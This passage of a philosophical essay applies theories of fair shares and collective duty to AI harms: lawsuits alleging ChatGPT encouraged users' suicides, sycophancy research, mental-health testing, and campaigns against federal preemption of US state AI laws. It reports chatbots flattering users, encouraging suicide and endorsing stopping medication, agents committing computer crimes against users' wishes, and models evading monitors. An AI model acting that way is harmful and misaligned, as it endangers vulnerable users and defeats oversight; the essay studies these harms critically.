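Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, saying that ChatGPT had cut their son off from the people who loved him and become his "suicide coach". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, though a family had brought a similar one against another chatbot company, Character.AI, the year before. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), ChatGPT responded to Shamblin's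 last messages with praise and a farewell.

Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the California cases so that one court could handle their common questions. There were 12 cases at first according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), or 13 according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

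The Lebanese family's son, Mathias Habib, died in April 2026 at the age of 15, a year after OpenAI withdrew the flattering update. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said the chatbot had made Mathias believe someone of his character was bound to suffer.

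Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, four months after Florida did. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. The same complaints raise concerns about AI agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes, and Iowa adds a separate count about how OpenAI tests such agents. The states' lawyers evidently thought they could sue over the concerns of both the AI ethics and catastrophic risk communities at once.

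These are allegations, and OpenAI is contesting the families' cases. One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The San Francisco Focal reports that OpenAI calls it a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families reply that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety, are defects in a product. A court could therefore reject a product liability claim without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to a death.

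### How many users are affected

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users. By September 2026 it had more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The last column of the table gives the number of users affected if the 2025 rates applied to a billion users, though the rates may have changed since.

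| Sign in a user's conversations that week | Share of users | Of 800 million | Of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many users would have been in distress anyway, and some may have got help sooner because of what the chatbot told them. But when this many people are at risk, even a rare kind of bad answer can affect thousands.

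OpenAI has done a good deal since the first lawsuits. It reported in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. By its own measure, 20–35% of those responses remained. In September 2026 it released MentalHealthBench, a set of tests that anyone can use, built with help from more than 80 licensed experts. The tests cover everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, which had been the focus of most earlier tests.

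OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested it with more than 4,000 prompts and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. Some protections worked, such as the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, the parent accounts received no alerts.

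### Who was already working on it

Both fields had studied parts of this harm, though it fell between them. In the 1960s, long before either community existed, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. He was alarmed at how quickly ordinary people formed delusions about it. In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind described a similar danger in a survey of the ethical and social risks of language models, warning that people who think of a model as human may rely on it too much or use it unsafely.

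Safety researchers started from a different concern, that a model trained to win human approval would learn to please people instead of telling them the truth. Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reported in 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them. A year later Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants, and found that human judges sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI later blamed a similar mechanism for the problems with its update.

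Medical researchers, who belong to neither community, had been testing phone assistants since at least 2016. That year, Adam Miner and colleagues found that Siri and three other assistants responded inconsistently to people who said they were depressed or suicidal.

The missing work was mostly between AI ethics and catastrophic risk research. The early sycophancy tests used political questions, poems and sums, so they didn't show what a model would tell someone who believed that strangers were sending them secret messages. Weidinger's survey described the danger but gave developers no test to run before release, though a safety researcher and a psychiatrist could have built one together in 2023.

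OpenAI still had enough evidence to act on. In March 2025, a month before the update, it published research with the MIT Media Lab that included a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. OpenAI had a duty to test its own model, and its own researchers were studying the problem, so this wasn't a duty gap.

### The case for stopping at a fair share

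Philosophers' standard example is a version of Singer's pond. In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska imagine ten children drowning and ten adults on the shore, each able to save all the children. Each adult ought to save one. The question is what the tenth adult must do if the other nine walk away.

L. Jonathan Cohen, Liam Murphy and David Miller hold different versions of the view that people who do their fair share need not do more, and each argues for it differently. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, defines a person's fair share as what they would have to do if everyone contributed as they should.

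In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) objects to principles like utilitarianism because they demand more from those who comply when others don't, not because they demand a lot. He thinks of beneficence as a shared task. Each of us owes a part of it, and that part doesn't grow when others fail to do theirs.

Miller argues, as Kugelberg and Stemplowska report, that the other nine adults remain responsible for the children they abandoned. If a fallen tree had blocked their path to the pond, nobody would be at fault. But the nine are moral agents, and passing their responsibility to the tenth adult would treat them like the tree.

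Cohen worries that if everyone knows conscientious people must do the work others leave undone, someone tempted to do nothing can reason that it will get done anyway.

Philosophers disagree about how far this view applies in an emergency. Horton reads Murphy as denying that a passer-by who has saved one child must save a second when another passer-by refuses to help. Kugelberg and Stemplowska instead read Murphy as allowing that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, though it would apply to repeated ones. They read Miller as recognizing a humanitarian obligation to step in, but not a duty of justice. Murphy's limit would still apply to chatbots, because a million users in crisis each week are a permanent problem, even though a single user in crisis is an emergency.

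### Why victims may still have a claim

Zofia Stemplowska accepts, for the sake of argument, that individual duties are shares of a collective duty, but she sees no reason to work out the shares only once. If five of the ten adults leave, ten children still need saving, so the remaining five should save two each. Murphy has to fix the shares at a particular moment, and any moment he picks looks arbitrary when people arrive at the pond at different times. Fixed shares also have an odd result if one adult quickly saves all ten children. The other nine would each still have a duty to save a child, though none would be left in the water.

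Miller is right that the nine remain responsible for what they failed to do. But as Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out, we don't usually think that a wrongdoer's responsibility excuses everyone else from helping the victim. They imagine a hospital with ten rabies patients. Someone deliberately used a sick dog to infect five of them, and the other five caught it from an animal by chance. All ten deserve an equal chance of treatment.

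In a 2008 blog post, *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that if it is unfair for a helper to have to give a little more because others shirked, it is much more unfair for someone in desperate need to suffer for the same reason.

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees that taking up the slack is unfair to the person who does it, but blames the people who shirk rather than the principle that requires others to step in. Suppose two adults could each easily save one of two children, but one does nothing because the other will just about manage to save both. The idle adult has wronged the child they ought to have saved, even though the child survives, and has also wronged the other adult by dumping a burden on them. Anja Karnein similarly separates the two relationships, and Finley is inclined to agree with her that the unfairness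 affects what the shirker may owe the rescuer in compensation but doesn't reduce what the victim is owed.

Horton takes a middle position. He thinks unfairness counts against a demand to do more, but only a little when the extra sacrifice is small, and more as the sacrifice grows. On this view, saving a second child from a shallow pond is plainly a duty, but giving up a career because other people won't do their part may not be.

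### Ten groups and a hundred units of work

Suppose that making chatbots safe for people in crisis takes 100 units of work, and that ten equally able groups owe 10 units each. Four groups do nothing. On the fair-share view, the other six still owe 10 units each, so 40 units are left undone. On the opposing view, the six divide the whole task among themselves, and each owes about 16.7 units, two thirds more than its original share.

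Someone who believes in taking up the slack can still accept a limit on the sacrifice it requires. Finley accepts one but doesn't try to say where it lies. The limited version in the table uses an illustrative limit of 14 units per group.

| Groups that contribute | Fair share: each does | Left undone | All the slack: each does | Limit of 14: each does | Left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
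| 7 | 10 | 30 | 14.3 | 14 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 40 | 16.7 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 14 | 30 |

The fair-share view is slightly less bleak than the table suggests. Chappell explains that it limits how much people must sacrifice, but doesn't require them to act as if everyone else were doing their part. When four groups drop out, the other six could use their 60 units on the most dangerous cases. The 40 units of work left undone would probably not be the most urgent.

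The limit of 14 units gives each of the four idle groups an excuse. If one of them had joined in, seven groups would have done 14 units each. More users would have been safe, but the original six would have worked just as hard. The idle group might admit that it failed the users but deny that it shifted any burden onto the six.

Finley replies to this kind of excuse with a case about an antidote that needs two ingredients, each held by a different person. If one person offers her ingredient and pleads with the other, who still refuses, the first isn't to blame for the patient's death. If neither is willing to help, both are to blame, though neither could have saved the patient alone. Likewise, none of the four idle groups can excuse itself by pointing to the other three. If all four had been willing, each of the six groups would have done only 10 units.

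### Shares that nobody agreed

In *Taking up the slack*, Miller (2013) frames the problem of slack for a group of agents who can avert a harm together and whose responsibility is divided fairly, so that "each knows what he or she must do". His examples include countries with fishing quotas. The two AI communities have nothing like a quota. Nobody has measured how much work is needed on chatbots and users in distress, or decided how to divide it between the people who study sycophancy and those who study over-reliance.

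This means that ethics researchers can't accuse safety researchers of failing to do a share they never had, and safety researchers can't defend themselves by saying "we've done our ten units." Equal shares would make little sense anyway, since Finley thinks that what people owe depends partly on what they can do. A swimmer who can save two children as easily as another can save one ought to save two.

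Finley's discussion of people who can choose which rescue to join gives specialists a better defence. Suppose Italy is rescuing migrants at sea, Bulgaria is rescuing migrants at its land border, and France is doing nothing. Italy can complain that France treats it unfairly. If France then starts to help Bulgaria, Italy has as much work as before, but it can no longer complain about France, which is now doing its share of the overall work. By the same reasoning, someone who works hard on preventing bioweapons attacks does not dump a burden on the people who study chatbots. Those people can complain about anyone who could help with some serious harm but does not do their share on any.

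That defence answers other researchers, but a user in crisis may still need something that only one specialist can give. Finley also stipulates that the two rescue efforts are equally good, and leaves open how much freedom people have to choose a less effective one.

### The company's duty comes first

The pond example is also misleading because none of the adults pushed the children in. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain that Murphy's shared task covers duties to help, but each of us bears the full duty not to harm people, whatever anyone else does. OpenAI made ChatGPT, chose what to reward in its training, earns money from it and can change it overnight. If the chatbot encourages a user to die, the company owes more than the tenth of the remedy that each of ten bystanders would owe.

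A chatbot company may owe a remedy even if it took reasonable care. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss an innocent person whom a careful justice system sends to prison. The officials did nothing wrong, but they may have a duty to put things right because they acted deliberately, unlike a boulder that traps someone in a cave. A company that deliberately releases a chatbot is more like the officials, so its duty to fix a dangerous pattern of answers doesn't depend on a jury finding that the product was defective.

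Suppose, then, that the company owes all 100 units and does only 60. On a strict fair-share view, the ten outside groups owe nothing, because they would have had nothing to do if everyone had complied. A reader of Chappell's post made this objection with a much graver example. If everyone in Nazi Germany had done as they should, there would have been no Holocaust to resist, so the view seems to imply that ordinary Germans owed no sacrifice to prevent it. Murphy could answer that shares should assume that everybody does their part in helping, not that nobody causes harm. The ten groups would then owe 4 units each.

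Cohen's worry about incentives is a serious one here. If charities and universities test chatbots for free, a company may be tempted to leave the testing to them. Finley points out that "expect" can mean either "predict" or "require". A company may predict that outsiders will do its testing, but it is still morally required to do the testing itself. Finley admits to having no answer if Cohen's point is purely psychological. Outsiders can reduce the temptation by making a company's neglect public. The Youth AI Safety Institute published its results and called on OpenAI to stop marketing the teenage version until it was safe, which made neglect more embarrassing for the company. Quietly fixing the problem for OpenAI might have had the opposite effect.

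### What may be asked of a specialist

None of this requires someone who studies loss of control to become an expert on suicide. But a specialist can sometimes do a lot of good with little effort, and in those cases their fair share of the work matters little.

A researcher who studies sycophancy because she thinks it is an early sign of deception might be reading conversations that users have donated to her project and find one in which a chatbot agrees with a man that he should stop taking his medication. She may be the first person other than the man to read it. She should tell the company and, if there is any way to reach him, someone qualified to help. This would take her only an hour or two, so Horton's complaint about unfairness has almost no weight here. Like the stranger who hears someone collapse on the phone, she also now knows of a particular person in trouble.

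The first people to notice that a user is in distress will often be company employees. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to find. Its members can't rescue everyone they read about, but they can tell their managers, who control the budget, what the team is missing. The managers would then have no excuse for not knowing.

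Being well placed to help can create a duty even when there is no particular victim. The sycophancy researcher already has a test for flattery. With a psychiatrist's help, she might adapt it in a week to cover users with delusions, which could take somebody else six months. She has good reason to do it, or at least to hand over the test and explain how it works. Asking her to spend the next five years on mental health would demand much more, and the earlier limits on personal sacrifice apply to that request.

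The duty to help is strongest for someone who is the only person able to. Suppose a company gives one outside laboratory access to an unreleased model to test for cyber-attacks, and a tester notices that the model encourages a user who mentions suicide. The tester can't leave this to AI ethicists, because no ethicist has access and nobody else outside the company will see the model before its release. The tester should report the problem and ask for time to check whether it happens again. This duty is the same whether other laboratories refused to take part or were never invited.

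But the only person there may not be competent to help. A machine learning researcher who tries to counsel a suicidal stranger by email could make things worse, and would do better to quickly find someone trained to do it.

These demands are modest because they are occasional. If the researcher found an alarming conversation every morning, stepping in would become a second job, and Murphy's objection to repeated rescues would begin to look right. The researcher could then fairly insist that the company hire people to read such conversations, and a company with more than a billion users a week could hardly call that too demanding.

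## The campaign to keep US state AI laws

No single researcher or charity could stop the US Congress from overriding state AI laws, whereas a researcher can report an alarming conversation alone. Since 2025, civil rights groups, unions, parents' organizations and groups worried about catastrophe have campaigned, often together, to keep the state laws, and so far they have largely succeeded. These groups have no common board or budget, and they disagree about which AI harms matter most, so if their alliance has a duty to the people it protects, it isn't obvious who bears that duty.

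### Narrow laws from broad legislatures

The best-known state AI laws are specialized, like the people who campaigned for them. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 deal with catastrophic risk. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes their transparency rules as substantially identical. The largest developers must publish frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of an advanced model.

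Colorado's 2024 AI law sought to protect consumers from biased algorithms by placing duties on developers, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). The law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the new law as based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, also calls it narrower than the old law but expects it to matter for the automated decisions it covers.

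| State law | Main concern | Main requirements | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Much the same, with some power for a state agency to add rules | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Much the same, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
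| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions about people | Mainly notices | January 2027 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York and Illinois starting dates, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the audit date.

The legislatures themselves don't specialize. California also makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and its new privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. A legislature can reasonably pass a narrow law because it can pass another the next year, once someone points out what the first one missed. A federal override would prevent states from filling those gaps.

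### Attempts to override the states

Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. In spring 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Shortly before the vote, its supporters shortened the freeze to five years and exempted child safety laws, but only where those laws put no undue burden on AI systems. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Six more attempts to preempt state AI laws followed.

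| Date | Attempt | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | A clause in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out of the text released on 7 December 2025 |
| 11 December 2025 | An executive order creating a task force to sue states and making some ineligible for certain broadband funds | In effect, but it can't repeal a state law |
| 20 March 2026 | A White House framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A recommendation to Congress |
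| 4 June 2026 | The draft Great American AI Act, with a three-year override | Replaced by a narrower bill |
| 1 July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal rules | A proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, with an override limited to three subjects | Before House committees |

Broadband Breakfast notes that no attempt to override state AI laws had become a statute by the end of November. But an attempt can matter without becoming law, as in Colorado, which weakened its own act while the Justice Department was suing.

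The campaigners faced their hardest choice over the draft of June 2026, in which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered catastrophic risk groups much of what they wanted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they judged whether a model might kill or injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. The draft also provided for independent auditors and gave $100 million a year to the federal centre that would oversee them.

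In exchange, for three years states would lose the power to make laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office acknowledged that this would override California's law on training data and part of another on watermarks. Both measures were largely AI ethics causes. Gebru, Bender and colleagues had asked in 2023 for laws that make companies disclose their training data. They had also wanted watermarks, as had the Future of Life Institute. So catastrophic risk groups could have gained federal audits partly in exchange for laws that the AI ethics community wanted.

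### Who signed together

The campaigners began mostly in separate groups. In June 2025, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights led more than 50 civil rights organizations in writing to senators, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). By November, more than 200 organizations of many different kinds had signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), the letter against the clause in the defence bill. They objected to losing laws against discrimination, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that harm children, and also warned of cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

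The signatories included the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which focuses on the dangers of advanced AI. Two and a half years after Gebru and her co-authors called longtermism a dangerous ideology, her institute and people who fear losing control of AI were asking Congress for the same thing.

The table lists some of the groups that signed this letter and the letter that Demand Progress organized in June 2026 against the Great American AI Act.

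| Organization | Main concern | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | AI ethics | Signed | Signed |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | AI ethics | Signed | Not listed |
| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Civil rights | Signed | Not listed |
| Common Sense Media | Children | Signed | Signed |
| Service Employees International Union | Labour | Signed | Signed |
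| Alliance for Secure AI | Catastrophic risk | Signed | Signed |
| Encode | Catastrophic risk, among others | Signed | Not listed |

A group's missing signature is weak evidence that it disagrees. Encode isn't on the June list, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 state lawmakers call on Congress to oppose Great American AI* reports that Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others gathered thousands of petitions against the override from voters in Massachusetts, part of which Trahan represents. Some groups preferred to write alone. The AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of 64 unions with nearly 15 million members, sent its own letter the day after the joint letter in November.

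The catastrophic risk groups rejected the bargain. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praising the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he opposed it, partly because states had already done far more for child safety and consumers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called overriding the states a "generational mistake". These groups also had their own reasons to oppose the draft, which would have replaced state laws on catastrophic risk too. Still, it gave them a good opportunity to sacrifice the AI ethics community's priorities for their own, and they campaigned against it.

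### Where they divided

Even in June the opponents wanted different things. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) refused to "support or amend" the draft and asked Congress to work on privacy, scams and chatbot liability instead. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". But the draft included federal audits, and someone who fears a catastrophe would see some value in those.

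Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written. He wanted "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress would override state rules on catastrophic risk only where it replaced them with stronger federal rules. He predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community, and some other opponents such as child safety advocates, would support such a bill or stay neutral.

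The sponsors moved towards this in July. Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports. It would still allow general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and rules for states' own purchasing. In *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Trahan's office, Bullock calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Nathan Calvin of Encode calls it meaningfully better than the draft, though both wanted further changes.

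Rep. Trahan's office chose remarks from people who liked the bill, so they are poor evidence of how many groups opposed it. The remarks also don't show a clean split between the communities, since people who had opposed the same measures were now deciding individually what to support. According to the office's *ICYMI*, Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the FRONTIER Act once the override no longer covered privacy, children and consumer protection.

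### Whether a movement can have duties

Stephanie Collins holds that only groups with a decision-making procedure have duties of their own. Her view rests on a division of groups into three kinds, which Gendreau summarizes. A "collective" has such a procedure, like a state or a few friends planning a weekend. A "coalition" has a common goal but no procedure, like everyone in the world who wants lower greenhouse gas emissions. A "combination" has neither, like the people who happen to be walking down a street.

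The same people can belong to groups of all three kinds. The Alliance for Secure AI is a collective. In November 2025 it was part of a coalition with the AI Now Institute, because both wanted the clause removed from the defence bill. When the question is how much to spend on control tests, the two may be only a combination. The question of what "the AI community" owes is therefore too vague until somebody specifies which people and which goal.

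Collins's view seems to leave a gap where only an organized group could do some good and no such group exists. She sets out the problem in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013):

1. Only moral agents can have duties to act.
2. A group is a moral agent only if it has enough structure.
3. Nobody can have a duty to do something they are unable to do.
4. Some valuable things can be done only by a structured group, and sometimes there isn't one.
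5. In such cases, no individual has a duty to do the thing, and there is no group to have it either.

Her answer is that individuals can have collectivization duties, which are duties to take steps towards forming a group that could act. Once the group exists, it takes on the duty to act. Suppose that in November 2025 no campaign had existed and a dozen policy directors had each noticed the clause in the defence bill. None of them would have had a duty to defeat it alone, because none of them could have. But each could have called the others, proposed a meeting and offered to draft a letter. The fact that one organization can't beat Congress would not have excused a director who did nothing.

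In the book that Gendreau reviews, Collins adds that the members of a loose group have this kind of duty only when no other group is better placed to meet the need. Collins also allows them to fulfill it without forming an organization, by responding to one another in ways that bring about the result. If Demand Progress is already collecting signatures, another group usually does better to sign than to start a rival letter.

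Bill Wringe rejects Collins's starting point. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), he argues that a group can have an obligation without being an agent, and he allows that the group might be as large as all of humanity. He says that only the people the obligation is addressed to need to be able to act, and he distinguishes them from the group that has it. On this view, humanity could have an obligation to prevent a catastrophe as long as some individuals can treat that obligation as a reason to act.

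Wringe's view makes sense of a common kind of criticism of social movements. People say that a movement for women's votes ought to have included poor women, or that environmentalists neglected the towns where factories closed. Collins would have to translate these criticisms into a long list of things that particular members failed to do, while Wringe could take them more or less literally and then ask what each member should have done. Wringe can also explain why the members' duties belong together, and why one member's task changes when another drops out.

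The disadvantage of blaming a movement is that it can excuse everyone in it. If "AI safety" neglected discrimination in 2023, no particular person has to respond to the criticism. Wringe's view avoids this result if critics name the people the obligation is addressed to, but they often name only the movement.

In *Distributing Collective Obligation* (2015), Sean Aas also holds that an unorganized collection of people can have an obligation. He argues that when the others won't cooperate and doing one's part would therefore be useless, a member must still stand ready to do it. For example, four neighbours could together lift a fallen tree off a car with somebody trapped inside. If three stay indoors, the fourth needn't try to lift it alone, but should be out on the road, ready to lift and calling to the others.

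In *What 'We'?* (2015), Holly Lawford-Smith thinks it is a mistake to talk about what an uncoordinated "we" ought to do, and unhelpful to a person deciding how to act. She asks what individuals ought to do instead. One alternative is for them to be mutually responsive, each adjusting their conduct to what others are doing or are willing to do. This is more practical than a duty to form an organization. The Massachusetts petitions and the AFL-CIO's separate letter pressed in the same direction, and merging them first would have wasted time.

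These views differ most on how to judge a movement that did nothing. Wringe and Aas can say that the movement itself failed, while Collins and Lawford-Smith will say only that its members did. The views differ much less on what a person should do now, since all of them call for paying attention to what others are doing and having some willingness to act with them.

### Schroeder's account of latitude

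Group duties might also explain why specialists have any freedom. Imperfect duties are puzzling because you must fulfill them, yet nobody can point to an occasion on which you must act. Noggle's response was that the duty is to adopt an end. S. Andrew Schroeder, in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence* (2014), proposes that imperfect duties belong to groups. On this view, the group must meet the need, but its members have some choice about who does what.

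If a village has to keep a footbridge safe, the duty is strict for the village as a whole but leaves each household some latitude. The village may not let the bridge rot, but a household can skip a particular Saturday's work, provided that enough households turn out over the year. A household that hates carpentry can help by bringing the tea.

This account fits specialization better than one on which each person has a separate duty to help. It explains why an auditor may leave control tests to others without treating catastrophe as unimportant. The tests are strictly required, but the requirement falls on a group, and the auditor is only one member. The account also suggests that the auditor's latitude depends on how the group is doing. If every household brings tea, some household has to bring something else. Each person who could enter a field therefore has a stronger duty to do so when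 nobody else will than when the field is crowded, even if the harms are equally bad.

Schroeder's proposal needs a group that can have the duty, but the people able to help with AI harms don't form a collective in Collins's sense. A defender could adopt Wringe's view that a group needn't be an agent to have a duty. Otherwise the duty has to be translated into duties for individuals, as Collins proposes, and the members must first take steps toward organizing. On either view, a specialist can't dismiss the remaining work as the group's problem.

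### What specialists owe one another

A coordination duty is a duty that a specialist has toward work outside their focus. Collins uses the phrase more narrowly, for the duty to respond to other members of a loose group, but several of the other duties derive from that one. The table lists six coordination duties, with rough guesses at what each takes to fulfill.

| Duty | Who mainly bears it | Usual cost |
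|---|---|---|
| Know the other field's main findings | Research directors, lobbyists and people who build safeguards | A few days' reading a year |
| Refer cases on | Anyone who takes complaints or tests models | An hour or two for each case |
| Do not obstruct | Everyone | Usually nothing, occasionally a bill they wanted |
| Speak accurately about their own scope | Anyone who speaks or writes in public | A sentence |
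| Defend shared preconditions | Organizations with policy staff | Hours for a letter, weeks for a campaign |
| Stand ready | Organizations with rare skills, access or influence | A named contact and some spare time |

People can't respond to one another if they don't know what the others are doing or why. This alone supports a duty to know the other field's main findings, whichever of the four philosophers is right about groups. The June 2026 draft shows how ignorance can do damage. Its sponsors said that states could still regulate how companies use AI, but not how they develop it. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* replied that the way to stop a model from explaining how to build a bioweapon, or from denying loans because of race, is to train it not to. A safety lobbyist who had never read about where bias comes from might have accepted the sponsors' assurance.

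The duty to refer cases follows from the ordinary duty to aid, as does the sycophancy researcher's duty to pass on the alarming conversation. Suppose an engineer calls a group that advises whistleblowers on weapons risks. She has seen her company hide tests showing that its hiring software marks down disabled applicants. The group doesn't have to take her case, but it should give her the name of someone who will. It wouldn't have to search for long, since the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund signed both joint letters alongside the Alliance for Secure AI.

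The duty not to obstruct comes from the duty not to harm people, so it doesn't depend on any theory of groups. This makes it stricter than the other duties, and it sometimes requires a group to sacrifice more. In a legislature, obstruction usually takes the form of a trade. A group may give up one of its own demands to get a bill passed, though it should still consider who would lose by it. But the training data law wasn't the safety groups' to trade away, and the people who would have lost by the trade had not agreed to it.

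A safety campaigner could object that federal audits might prevent a disaster, while losing a summary of training data is a small loss. That might be right if those were the only two options, since the duty not to set others back has limits when enough is at stake. But campaigners are rarely sure that a sponsor's first offer is final. Seven weeks after the draft came out, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill that kept the audits and overrode much less state law. Anyone who had accepted the June terms would have given up other people's protections unnecessarily.

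The duty applies to AI ethics groups as well. Bullock gives reasons to think that state laws on catastrophic risk are not enough on their own. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a minimal framework, and Illinois will let companies choose and pay their own auditors, with no agency writing rules to keep the auditors strict. A civil rights group may reasonably fight a federal bill that would override civil rights laws. If a later bill left those laws untouched, blocking it only to keep bargaining power would obstruct the other community's work. Whether the FRONTIER Act is such a bill depends partly on how courts would read it, including whether its ban on new audit duties would stop a state from requiring developers to hire outside auditors to look for bias.

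Specialists' accuracy about their scope is partly a matter of honesty, but it also matters because other people decide where to work based on what specialists claim to have covered. Bullock describes his scope well. He tells readers "I am an AI safety guy", lists parts of the draft he won't discuss, such as education and labour data, and explains that he omits them because they have little to do with catastrophe, not because they are unimportant. Readers are therefore unlikely to think he has cleared the whole bill. A group that rates bills for "AI safety" could likewise state on its scorecard that it hasn't assessed their effect on discrimination.

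Both communities' work requires that states have the power to legislate and that whistleblowers have protection. In a letter about the override published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a whistleblower coalition discusses the death of Adam Raine. OpenAI's systems had reportedly detected warning signs in his conversations, but the coalition argued that no employee would have had legal protection for reporting such concerns outside the company. An employee who finds that a model can evade its monitors needs the same protection. Bullock criticizes the June draft because it would protect only people who report a breach of federal law, and a company might create a grave danger without breaking federal law.

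Groups can benefit from state AI laws without helping to defend them, so each has a motive to leave the work to the others. If each owes a fair share of that work, signing a letter is about the smallest share it could contribute. The burden falls on organizations with policy staff, since it would be silly to ask a doctoral student in interpretability to follow the defence bill through committee.

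The duty Aas describes is to stand ready, which takes little effort until somebody needs help. Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. By 18 June, more than 130 groups had sent Congress a letter against it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). That was fast for organizations that shared only an opponent, and it must have helped that many of them had signed a letter together seven months earlier.

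The campaigners saved the states' power to regulate AI, but in May 2026 Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, the best known of its kind, lost many of its requirements, while New York and Illinois were adding laws on catastrophic risk. Safety groups that had benefited from civil rights groups' signatures in November had a reason to ask in the spring whether those groups wanted help in Colorado. Their help might not have changed anything. But people who join a common defence only when their own laws are at risk are not standing ready in Aas's sense.

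Some of these duties lapse if the other side ignores them. Each side must still be honest and not obstruct people, however badly the other behaves. It must also still pass on an urgent case, because the victim needs the help. But a group that has helped with three campaigns and received no help in return could reasonably spend less time on the fourth.

### Agreement without a common theory

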